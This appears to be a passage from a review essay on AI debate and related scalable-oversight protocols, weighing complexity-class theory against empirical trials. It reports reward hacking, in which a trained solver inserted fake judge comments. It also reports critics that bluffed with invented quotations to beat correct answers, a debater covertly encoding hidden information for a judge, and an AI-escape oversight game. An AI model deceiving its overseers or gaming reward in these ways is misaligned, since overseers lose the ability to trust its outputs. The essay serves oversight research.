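Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies a different cost, which is how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before they agree about an objective. For two perfectly rational agents and one task with D possible states, the number is at most on the order of

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where they agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A task with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states, so this could mean a billion messages. If the agents started with the same beliefs, an earlier result by Aaronson would reduce the number to about 1/(δε²), or 1,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1, however many states there were.

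Nayebi also proves a lower bound and concludes from it that no method can avoid the overhead of agreeing on exponentially many tasks or among exponentially many agents. Limited computing power and noisy messages add exponential slowdowns.

These results suggest that an AI system's capability and willingness to cooperate won't by themselves make agreement easy to reach. Much depends on how similar its beliefs are to ours at the start. The results don't show that debate is infeasible, because a debate only has to settle the question in front of the judge. They are also worst-case bounds, which could turn out to be as poor a guide to practice as NP-completeness was for SAT solvers.

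### More than one way to win honestly

Even if training did produce optimal debaters, we might not know how they would behave. For example, a debater arguing correctly that a drug works could have many sound studies to choose from and cite the ones that also make a particular manufacturer look good. The verdict would be right and every statement true, but the judge would form a favourable view of the company.

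Holland and colleagues analyse this problem in doubly-efficient debate. Alice has to predict the probability of each step's outcome, but the judge tolerates small errors, so she can shift her predictions up or down to convey something unrelated to the question. With K = 1, the judge allows errors of up to about 0.17 percentage points. If a debate has a million steps that should each be like a fair coin toss, Alice could shift every probability up to 50.1 per cent or every one down to 49.9 per cent. The number of heads would then be about 501,000 or 499,000, and chance usually changes it by only about 500. Someone who knew what to look for could tell which way she had shifted the probabilities about 98 per cent of the time.

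Each step contains very little information, but the total grows in proportion to the number of steps. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent errors over many consecutive steps, which would limit this tactic but give the judge more work. They don't claim this would stop Alice from conveying hidden information in other ways.

This example is mathematical and involves no trained models. But it shows a gap in the ranking, because accessing a complexity class requires only that the final answers be right.

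### Learning what the judge will accept

Lechner and colleagues ask whether debaters could learn to play well. They think an AI system's main advantage over people will be what it has learned, partly because of the extended Church–Turing thesis, which says that an ordinary or quantum computer can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If the thesis is right, even an extremely capable AI system can't efficiently solve problems that are too hard for all such computers.

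In their model, the debaters don't know exactly how the judge decides, only that the judge belongs to a known set of possible judges. In each round they receive a question, propose an answer, exchange arguments and hear the verdict, but they are never told the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many wrong answers the debaters propose.

They find that rewarding debaters for winning can fail badly. In the worst case, the debater attacking the proposed answer faces an opponent who is always right, so it loses every round whatever it does. Every strategy therefore counts as optimal, including never raising a real objection. In one example, this leads to wrong answers in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. If the attacker is instead penalised only for losing rounds it could have won, the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

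Even with this better objective, debaters who compete can do much worse than debaters who cooperate. One of the examples has two kinds of question:

- For the numbered questions, everyone knows that the answer is no. But to win with that answer, the proposer has to guess which of two arguments the judge will accept, and each new question needs a new guess.
- Question e has an unknown answer, and the judge always gives the right verdict on it, whatever the debaters say.

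Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because after one verdict on question e they know everything they need. Competing debaters can make mistakes in half of all rounds, apparently because the numbered questions can make even the best proposer lose half the time. A proposer that tosses a coin whenever it gets question e does no worse than that, so it counts as optimal in the worst case.

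The result shows that a proposer can be optimal in the worst case and still play very poorly, so a guarantee of worst-case optimality wouldn't be enough to establish premise (C). It doesn't show that competition usually prevents learning, because a sensible competing proposer would remember the verdict on e and also make at most one mistake.

Wrong verdicts cause a more serious problem. Suppose that cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes if the judge were always right. Lechner and colleagues prove that, for some sets of possible judges, k wrong verdicts force any learner to make on the order of kd mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each question and k of the labels are wrong, the number is closer to

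k + √(kL) + L

where L is the corresponding measure of how hard the task is to learn. With 100 wrong verdicts and d and L both equal to 20, this is about 165 mistakes in the ordinary case and 2,000 in debate, ignoring constant factors. Over 10,000 debates, a judge who was wrong 1 per cent of the time could leave the debaters wrong 20 per cent of the time.

The lower bound relies on specially constructed sets of judges, and real judges may be easier to learn from. But the best general guarantee from Lechner and colleagues is an average of at most 16kd mistakes, which also grows with the product of k and d.

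## Debate measured against simpler forms of supervision

Debate has more experimental evidence behind it than any other protocol on Hubinger's list. Before comparing it with the others, we should ask whether it works better than supervision without an opposing debater. The judge could answer alone or question a single adviser, as in consultancy. In training, the judge could simply score a model's answers.

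### Early trials with a hidden text

Most of the early trials used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Julian Michael describes the design in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge can't see. They argue for different answers and can back them up with certified quotations from the story. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

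In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debate with people in every role and found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, however, judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. When skilled human debaters replaced AI ones, debate became more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Zhang and colleagues point out that many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, and making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges.

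All these trials hid the text from the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested judges without that restriction. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine datasets, covering reading, mathematics, coding, logic and images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models.

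Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did not always beat a judge answering alone. When the questions depended on an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though all the judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate.

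### Why hiding the text matters

Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain in a story knew about a leak, and the story includes a sentence confirming that he did. The debater with the right answer can settle the question by quoting that sentence. In the theory, a single move that the judge can check corresponds to NP.

In the hidden-text trials, debate may help mainly by retrieving facts the judge lacks, which a good search tool might also do. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE instead concerns a judge who lacks only time. In a debate about counting primes, for example, the judge doesn't have time to count them all, and the debate helps by narrowing the disagreement to one number.

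The original debate paper had a similar limitation. In its experiments, a judge had to classify an image from the limited information the debaters revealed.

An opponent does contribute something in these trials, because it can quote the damaging sentence, which a consultant who has to argue that the captain didn't know has no reason to do. This could help an expert who has no time to read hundreds of pages of company records. But the trials are evidence that opponents bring out facts, not that they help a judge with questions that require more computation than the judge can do.

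### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Consultancy may also be too easy to beat, because a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half the time. A recent trial shows how much this affects the comparison with debate.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked whether debate helps people who already hold strong views. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. Experts had checked each claim against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, using sources the experimenters supplied. Each session had three rounds, and the participants could ask questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before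 and after a session, based on 448 sessions for each protocol.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 56.0 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The difference was 15 points for judges with mainstream views, but under 5 points and not statistically significant for sceptics.

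Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Always saying "50 per cent" would score 0.25, so the judges' confidence after a debate was only slightly more informative than that.

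Rahman and colleagues also report separate results for consultants who argued for the right answer and for the wrong one. When their figures are combined, judges were right in about 84 per cent of sessions when the consultant was right and 37 per cent when the consultant was wrong. If those rates held, a consultant who was right more than about 70 per cent of the time would make judges more accurate than debate did. Even if judges never caught a mistaken consultant, the threshold would rise only to about 84 per cent.

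Current models can exceed such thresholds on many questions. In 2024 trials by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer on 88 per cent of the questions with an article and 84 per cent of the text questions without one. The researchers used these choices to compare "open" versions of the two protocols, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it prefers. When the article was hidden from the judges, they were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did better in open consultancy.

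The kinds of errors judges make matter as well as their overall accuracy. In open consultancy, the judge was about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. For training, catching more errors may justify rejecting more right answers, because a model rewarded for its mistakes will learn to repeat them. In this comparison, debate made judges more sceptical of a capable adviser, which helps most when the adviser is often wrong.

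### Human and model judges on unfamiliar facts

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without hiding a text from the judge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that it only funded research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

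They collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, but the main comparison uses only two of them. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer abandoned it. Because most of the group started with the wrong answer, reading anything confusing enough to make everyone guess would also have raised accuracy, to about 50 per cent, but the changes weren't random. In consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

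The evidence that debate beats consultancy here is weaker than the evidence that debate helps. The debate and consultancy groups started 10 points apart and finished 9 points apart. With groups of this size, the final difference has a standard error of about 7.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Judges who began with a false general belief about the topic improved from 20 to 44 per cent accuracy after the debate, which is still below 50 per cent.

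The results for model judges were mixed. Carro and colleagues tested most of these judges both with and without a prompt telling them to hold a particular belief. The table shows some of the results without the prompt.

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | No |
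| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | Yes |

Help from a consultant reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent. When a prompt told the model to hold a false belief about the topic, debate pushed it further towards that belief and reduced its accuracy from 13 to 8 per cent. The model may just have been following instructions, though, since the prompt asked it both to keep to a perspective and to give up that perspective for good reasons.

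Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The model judges had probably seen most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn and could still be misled. The human judges had much more to learn. If this is right, the problem with hidden texts also applies to the human results, because the debaters' knowledge plays the same role as the story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) fits this explanation, since it found gains only where the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could.

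### Training by debate

The experiments described so far prompt models to debate but don't train them to. The theory is about models that have learned to win, so it doesn't directly predict how prompted models will behave. Early attempts at training had mixed success. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported a gain in accuracy on questions about a story the judge couldn't see, after an earlier project had failed to find a significant one.

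The most informative test so far is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's reward is the score it gets from another model, the judge. Reward hacking happens when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

They used competition mathematics because a program can check the final answers. The training itself didn't use those answers, so the experiment imitates tasks where nobody has an answer key. The model they trained was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. By itself, the judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems. They compared three ways of training:

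- In the baseline, Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. Her reward is the share of eight separate verdicts in her favour.
- In debate, Bob first writes a short critique of Alice's solution. If Alice's reward is r, Bob's is 1 − r. The same model learns both roles.
- As an upper reference point, Alice's reward depends on the true answer.

On problems it hadn't trained on, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent in the baseline, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with the true answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and the result with true answers.

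The results after the peak matter more. In the baseline, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Alice learned to write solutions containing comments that seemed to come from the judge or Bob, and by 60 per cent of the way through training almost every solution contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. This would be valuable on tasks without an answer key, where developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

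The stability could partly come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, so the same number of steps changed her less. They also had only three baseline runs and four debate runs. They calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

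Simpler ways of helping the judge had little success, so making the judge's task look easier isn't enough. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than in the baseline. Requiring Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and led to a worse decline.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She soon learned during training to ignore this instruction, and she reached about the same peak accuracy as before, with or without Bob. They call this a mild test, because a model with a learned tendency to deceive might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

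### When the critic exploits the judge

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think players trained to debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They limited Bob to 50 to 150 words, which kept the game balanced but may also have prevented him from explaining subtle errors.

Even with the limit, Bob didn't become an honest critic. The standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and his behavior followed the reward. Some of his critiques identified real gaps, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem.

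Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, argue that this is acceptable in principle. Developers would deploy only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so Bob can behave like an aggressive lawyer as long as Alice learns to answer correctly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton are less comfortable with how Bob persuades the judge, since limiting him could let subtle mistakes through.

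Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found a more serious version of the problem. They also trained models on competition mathematics with a weaker judge, but the critic learned to win with harsh, unfounded criticism, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The accuracy of the solutions still kept rising, and ended up between the levels reached by training without a critic and by training on the true answers.

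A protocol can train a model well even when its verdicts are too unreliable for anyone to use. Suppose the judge accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Its verdict on a correct solution is usually wrong, but correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average as wrong ones, so training still favours correct solutions. Wells and colleagues ran each version only once and put more effort into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts, so they don't treat the gain over the baseline as established.

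It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitates training by generating many answers and favouring those the judge scores highest. The main experiments used 28 questions on programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. On the programming questions, selecting by the judge's score alone made the answers more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reversed this. Also favouring the most effective critiques made no further measurable difference.

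Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that critics that weren't trained alongside Alice did not improve on the baseline. The difference may come from how strongly each method optimizes against the judge. Choosing among 20 answers can only find tricks the model already uses occasionally, but a long training run can develop new ones, which a fixed critic may fail to expose.

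Arcadia Alignment also compared debate with letting the solver think for longer, using about as many extra words as the debate would take. Debate did better on the programming questions and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the formal proofs. Most trials omit this comparison, although extra thinking is often the obvious alternative use of the same computing power.

### How the results compare with the complexity argument

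The complexity argument correctly predicted that an opponent can help a judge, and that a judge as capable as the debaters has little to gain from debate. It also suggests that more skilled debaters should produce better verdicts. Khan and colleagues found this in debates about stories the judge could not read, and the 2024 trials by Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect across a wider range of tasks. But a lawyer with no knowledge of complexity theory would probably have made the same predictions from experience in court, so these successes are weak evidence for complexity theory in particular.

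Other results conflict with what the proofs would suggest. A judge who never makes mistakes can't lose accuracy by hearing a debate, because the judge can always ignore it and answer alone. Yet debate made several model judges less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B fell from well above chance to roughly chance. In the proofs, a critic also can't beat a correct answer that Alice defends perfectly, but critics in training learned to beat correct answers regularly. They could do this just by overstating their criticism, without obfuscated arguments, the failure that theorists have studied most closely.

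The theory's model of the judge failed in the experiment where Bob tried to convince the judge of the truth. Bob learned to tell Alice's right solutions from her wrong ones when Kenton and colleagues rewarded him for giving his own verdict, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The PSPACE theorem assumes that an honest debater who has found the decisive point can show it to the judge and win, yet Bob could often tell who was right and still fail to persuade the judge.

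The theory doesn't address many of the things that determined whether training worked, such as the learning rate, the limit on Bob's words and whether he learned alongside Alice. It also doesn't explain how solutions can improve during training while verdicts get worse.

The successful training experiment also doesn't test the many-move debates that give debate its PSPACE result. Its main version has only two moves, a solution and a critique, which gives Σ₂P. The theoretical reason to expect this experiment to work therefore doesn't depend on any proof about longer debates.

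## Does the order of the classes match the order of measured results?

Premise (D) is that, other things being equal, a protocol with a larger complexity class oversees more accurately. In Hubinger's revised list, from *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, debate ranks above imitation learning and below everything else. This gives three predictions that experiments could check:

- More rounds of debate should help, because a debate with a fixed number of moves reaches only a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy.
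- Debate with cross-examination (NEXP) should beat plain debate.
- Amplification, recursive reward modelling and market making (EXP) should at least match debate.

Strictly, the theory predicts a tie on any question that debate can already settle, so a protocol higher on the list should do better on some questions and no worse on the rest. The classes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* are also only lower bounds. If a lower-ranked protocol outperformed a higher one in practice, that would be evidence against using the list to predict results, but it wouldn't contradict the proofs.

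### More rounds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests extra rounds most directly. A stronger model writes a solution, and a critic, played by the same model, agrees or disagrees with it and explains why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. In the baseline, the stronger model defends its own solution with no critic. The judge can read the whole problem in both cases, so debate can't help just by revealing text the judge couldn't see. The questions are 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid.

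Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of an F1 score for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. The F1 score for right solutions combines the share of accepted solutions that are right with the share of right solutions that the judge accepts. The score for wrong solutions does the same for rejections. If 70 per cent of solutions are right, a judge that accepts everything is 70 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41 per cent, because it never catches a wrong solution.

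The last two columns of the table show how often the judge itself worked through the problem when it reached a correct verdict, according to a review of the transcripts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked, consultancy (%) | Judge checked, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
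| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67 | 53 |

Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points. The 7-point gap comes from a rerun of the first pairing with a simpler prompt, which improved consultancy. In those three pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions under debate and rejected right ones about as often. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, at least on the programming problems, where using two independent consultants didn't close the gap.

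Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. This made no measurable difference, and in the successful pairings judges reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Rebuttals might still be useful during training, which the experiment didn't cover.

The theory suggests why one critique would be enough for programming problems. A wrong program fails on some input, and the critic only has to name that input. The judge can then work out what the program should do with it. A rebuttal could protect a right solution from a false objection. But the critics' usual mistake was to approve wrong solutions, so there were few false objections to answer.

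Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also found no significant difference between two-turn and four-turn debates. They argue that a judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because a judge who believes whatever a model says will be very accurate without overseeing anything if the model is usually right. They instead measure how much more an agent gains by arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. Under their scoring rule, this is twice the difference in the judge's confidence in the agent between the two cases, so a judge who believes everything scores zero.

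They used 100 grade-school arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Halving their scores gives the difference in confidence:

| Protocol | Difference in the judge's confidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62 |
| One argument from one side | 61 |
| Consultancy, 2 or 4 turns | 14 to 18 |
| Debate, 2 turns | 69 |
| Debate, 4 turns | 68 to 71 |

Debate did best, but only slightly better than the judge alone. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument from the same kind of agent, which suggests that questioning the agent made this judge easier to mislead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that extra turns should matter only for problems higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and that their test problems may have been too simple. They very likely were, since grade-school arithmetic problems take only a few steps and the judge could usually solve them unaided.

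The clearest benefit from an extra round appears in the training experiments by Kenton and colleagues. In one, they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself. They then trained Alice with no critic, with a critique from Bob, and with a critique followed by her own reply. Each added turn kept the judge's verdicts closer to the truth and made Alice's solutions more accurate. With the reply, the weakened judge trained Alice almost as well as the normal judge did with a critique alone. Preliminary runs with the normal judge showed no benefit from the reply.

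The extra round helped when the judge could do less unaided, which looks like what the theory predicts, but the transcripts suggest a different explanation. Bob often bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question, and the weakened judge was easily swayed. Alice answered with capital letters and accusations of her own. Her reply probably helped by undoing some of the effect of Bob's bluffs, which the judge in the PSPACE proof would never have believed.

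### The critic, the judge and the gap between them

The number of rounds didn't determine where debate worked, so Elasky and colleagues looked for another explanation. They first considered whether a debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them. The debaters solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems alone and scored 76 to 91 per cent when checking a solution. Every debater was better at checking, so this gap couldn't explain why debate failed in two pairings.

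Comparing the critic with the judge did separate the three successful pairings from the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that saw only the solution, while in the other two there was almost no difference. The judges in the successful pairings also treated the critic's statement as a claim to check, and their scores were within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two, the judges checked less once the critic had made its statement, and tended to summarise the disagreement as if it were testimony.

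Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can't establish a general law. A measure unrelated to success would still have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two. The two conditions also failed in the same pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Because the puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, the pairings don't cleanly separate the critic's advantage from broader differences in capability.

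A study with human judges supports both conditions, although it didn't involve debate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI system was right 87.7 per cent of the time, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right 80.6 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI system 60.5 per cent. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

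Giving the raters search results and quotations for those sentences raised it further, to 91.3 per cent. When the assistant also showed its verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much. As in the debates, the result depended on which party was more accurate on the questions and on whether the judge checked the evidence or deferred. As raters improved with practice, the search results stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful.

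The kind of judge may also matter, since debate helped human judges but not most of the model judges in the trials by Carro and colleagues.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a broader predictor, the difference in general capability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They measured it with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage should win about 10 games in 11. Models played four games that stand in for oversight: debate; Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer among them; a simulation of an AI system trying to escape from its developer; and a game involving sabotaged code.

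"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses its results to estimate how likely a chain of overseers is to succeed when each model supervises a somewhat stronger one and oversight has to work at every step. For a total gap of 400 Elo points between the first overseer and the final system, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the sabotage game and 9.4 per cent in the escape simulation. All four estimates were lower for stronger systems.

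Elasky and colleagues cite these figures as showing that debate had the highest success rate of the protocols tested. But debate's 51.7 per cent is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a debater at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games. The four games are also different tasks, so the figures don't rank ways of supervising the same work.

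The results within debate are more useful. On three of the four sets of questions, generally more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. A developer could therefore choose a more capable judge, regardless of debate's complexity class.

Debate helped most when the critic was better than the judge, and oversight failed more often as the overseen system's capability lead over the overseer grew. These results are compatible because Elasky and colleagues measured how much debate adds, whereas Engels and colleagues measured how often the overseer succeeds in the end. A weak judge can gain a lot from a critic and still be wrong more often than a strong judge with no help.

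### Protocols ranked above debate

Cross-examination should be easy to test with language models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a method in which the experimenter only has to erase a debater's memory of the debate before it answers. No published experiment seems to have compared debate with and without cross-examination while keeping everything else the same. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination in their trials with people, but they introduced it along with other changes and didn't measure its effect. Holland and colleagues use "debate with cross-examination" to mean doubly-efficient debate, and their results are mathematical.

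Amplification has a longer experimental history. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tried it on small algorithmic problems, with a program standing in for the human. In 2021 Wu and colleagues trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then combining the summaries. Neither group compared amplification with debate.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) points out that decomposition generally has to solve all the subproblems, while methods based on criticism can follow one disputed branch to the end. This difference in the amount of work could matter a great deal to a developer, but it doesn't affect the ranking, which places amplification above debate.

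Nobody seems to have compared recursive reward modelling with debate either. The fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues tested resembles one step of recursive reward modelling, because an AI system helps a person judge another system's output, but their experiments didn't include debate.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, November 2025) reports the only trial of market making. One copy of a model estimated how likely a claim was to be true, and another copy wrote whatever argument would change that estimate most. The two copies repeated this until the last three estimates were within 0.2 of each other, or until there were ten estimates. Gho and colleagues tested 16 models on questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

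The final answers were usually more accurate than the first ones, but the gains varied widely. The Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the questions, while the averages for the GPT models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7. One Qwen model gained 20 points on questions about justice, and one Llama model lost 3.5 on questions about everyday morality. The comparison with the first answer doesn't rule out that some of the gain came just from letting the model reconsider several times.

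Gho and colleagues also report that market making was up to 8 per cent more accurate than debate. This is the only direct comparison between debate and a scheme ranked above it, and it agrees with the ranking. But they acknowledge that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations.

A more basic problem is that the experiment had no judge to supervise the models. In Hubinger's scheme, one model predicts what a separate judge will think after hearing the arguments. Here the model estimated the answer for itself, and the arguments came from a copy with the same abilities. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies acted in good faith. Their results show that a model can often improve its own answers this way, but not that a weaker judge could use market making to supervise a stronger model.

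### A rival with no complexity class

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a protocol that isn't on the list. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the specific premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, each model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

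The experiment used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. Judges averaged 62.1 per cent with disagreement resolution and 49.2 per cent with debate. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of them.

Since exactly one model was right, a judge who tossed a coin between the two initial answers would be right 50 per cent of the time on average, slightly more often than with debate. Always choosing the stronger model's initial answer in each pair would give 64.6 per cent, more than either protocol.

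The judge also did very little in disagreement resolution. The models agreed in almost every case. Jiang and colleagues examined 607 of these agreements with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and it accepted the shared answer in 605. It behaved much like the judge who believes everything, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave as an example of high accuracy without oversight. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth. If that is true, the protocol is a sensible way to combine the models' knowledge, but a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would not protect against a false answer that both models preferred.

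The advantage over debate also depended on the judge. For one pair of models, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest judges but about 3 points worse with stronger ones.

Another comparison in the same experiment casts more doubt on the ranking. In "double consultancy", each model wrote its arguments without seeing the other's, and the judge read both sets. Judges averaged 57.0 per cent, almost 8 points more than after a debate between the same models on the same questions. The main difference was that the debaters could reply to each other. On the hardest set of questions, judges averaged about 55 per cent with separate arguments and 38 per cent with debate, which is well below chance and couldn't happen to the ideal judge in the proofs.

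### Shallow tasks or a failed ranking?

| Protocol | Class | Direct evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with more rounds | Rises towards PSPACE | Elasky and colleagues; Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues | No measurable gain, except with a weakened judge |
| Amplification (weak HCH) | EXP | No comparison with debate | Unknown |
| Recursive reward modelling | EXP | No comparison with debate | Unknown |
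| Market making | EXP | Gho and colleagues | Up to 8 per cent better than debate, but with no weaker judge |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | No comparison with plain debate | Unknown |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | R | None | Unknown |
| Disagreement resolution | None assigned | Jiang and colleagues | 13 points better than debate, assuming honest models |

No study has compared two protocols from different rows of Hubinger's list using the same models, the same weaker judge and the same questions. The evidence for a reversal is therefore much weaker than in linear programming, where engineers could run simplex and the ellipsoid method on the same programs. These results could still mean that the ranking fails, since extra rounds usually made no difference, replies sometimes made judges worse, and the critic's advantage over the judge was a better guide to whether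 debate would help.

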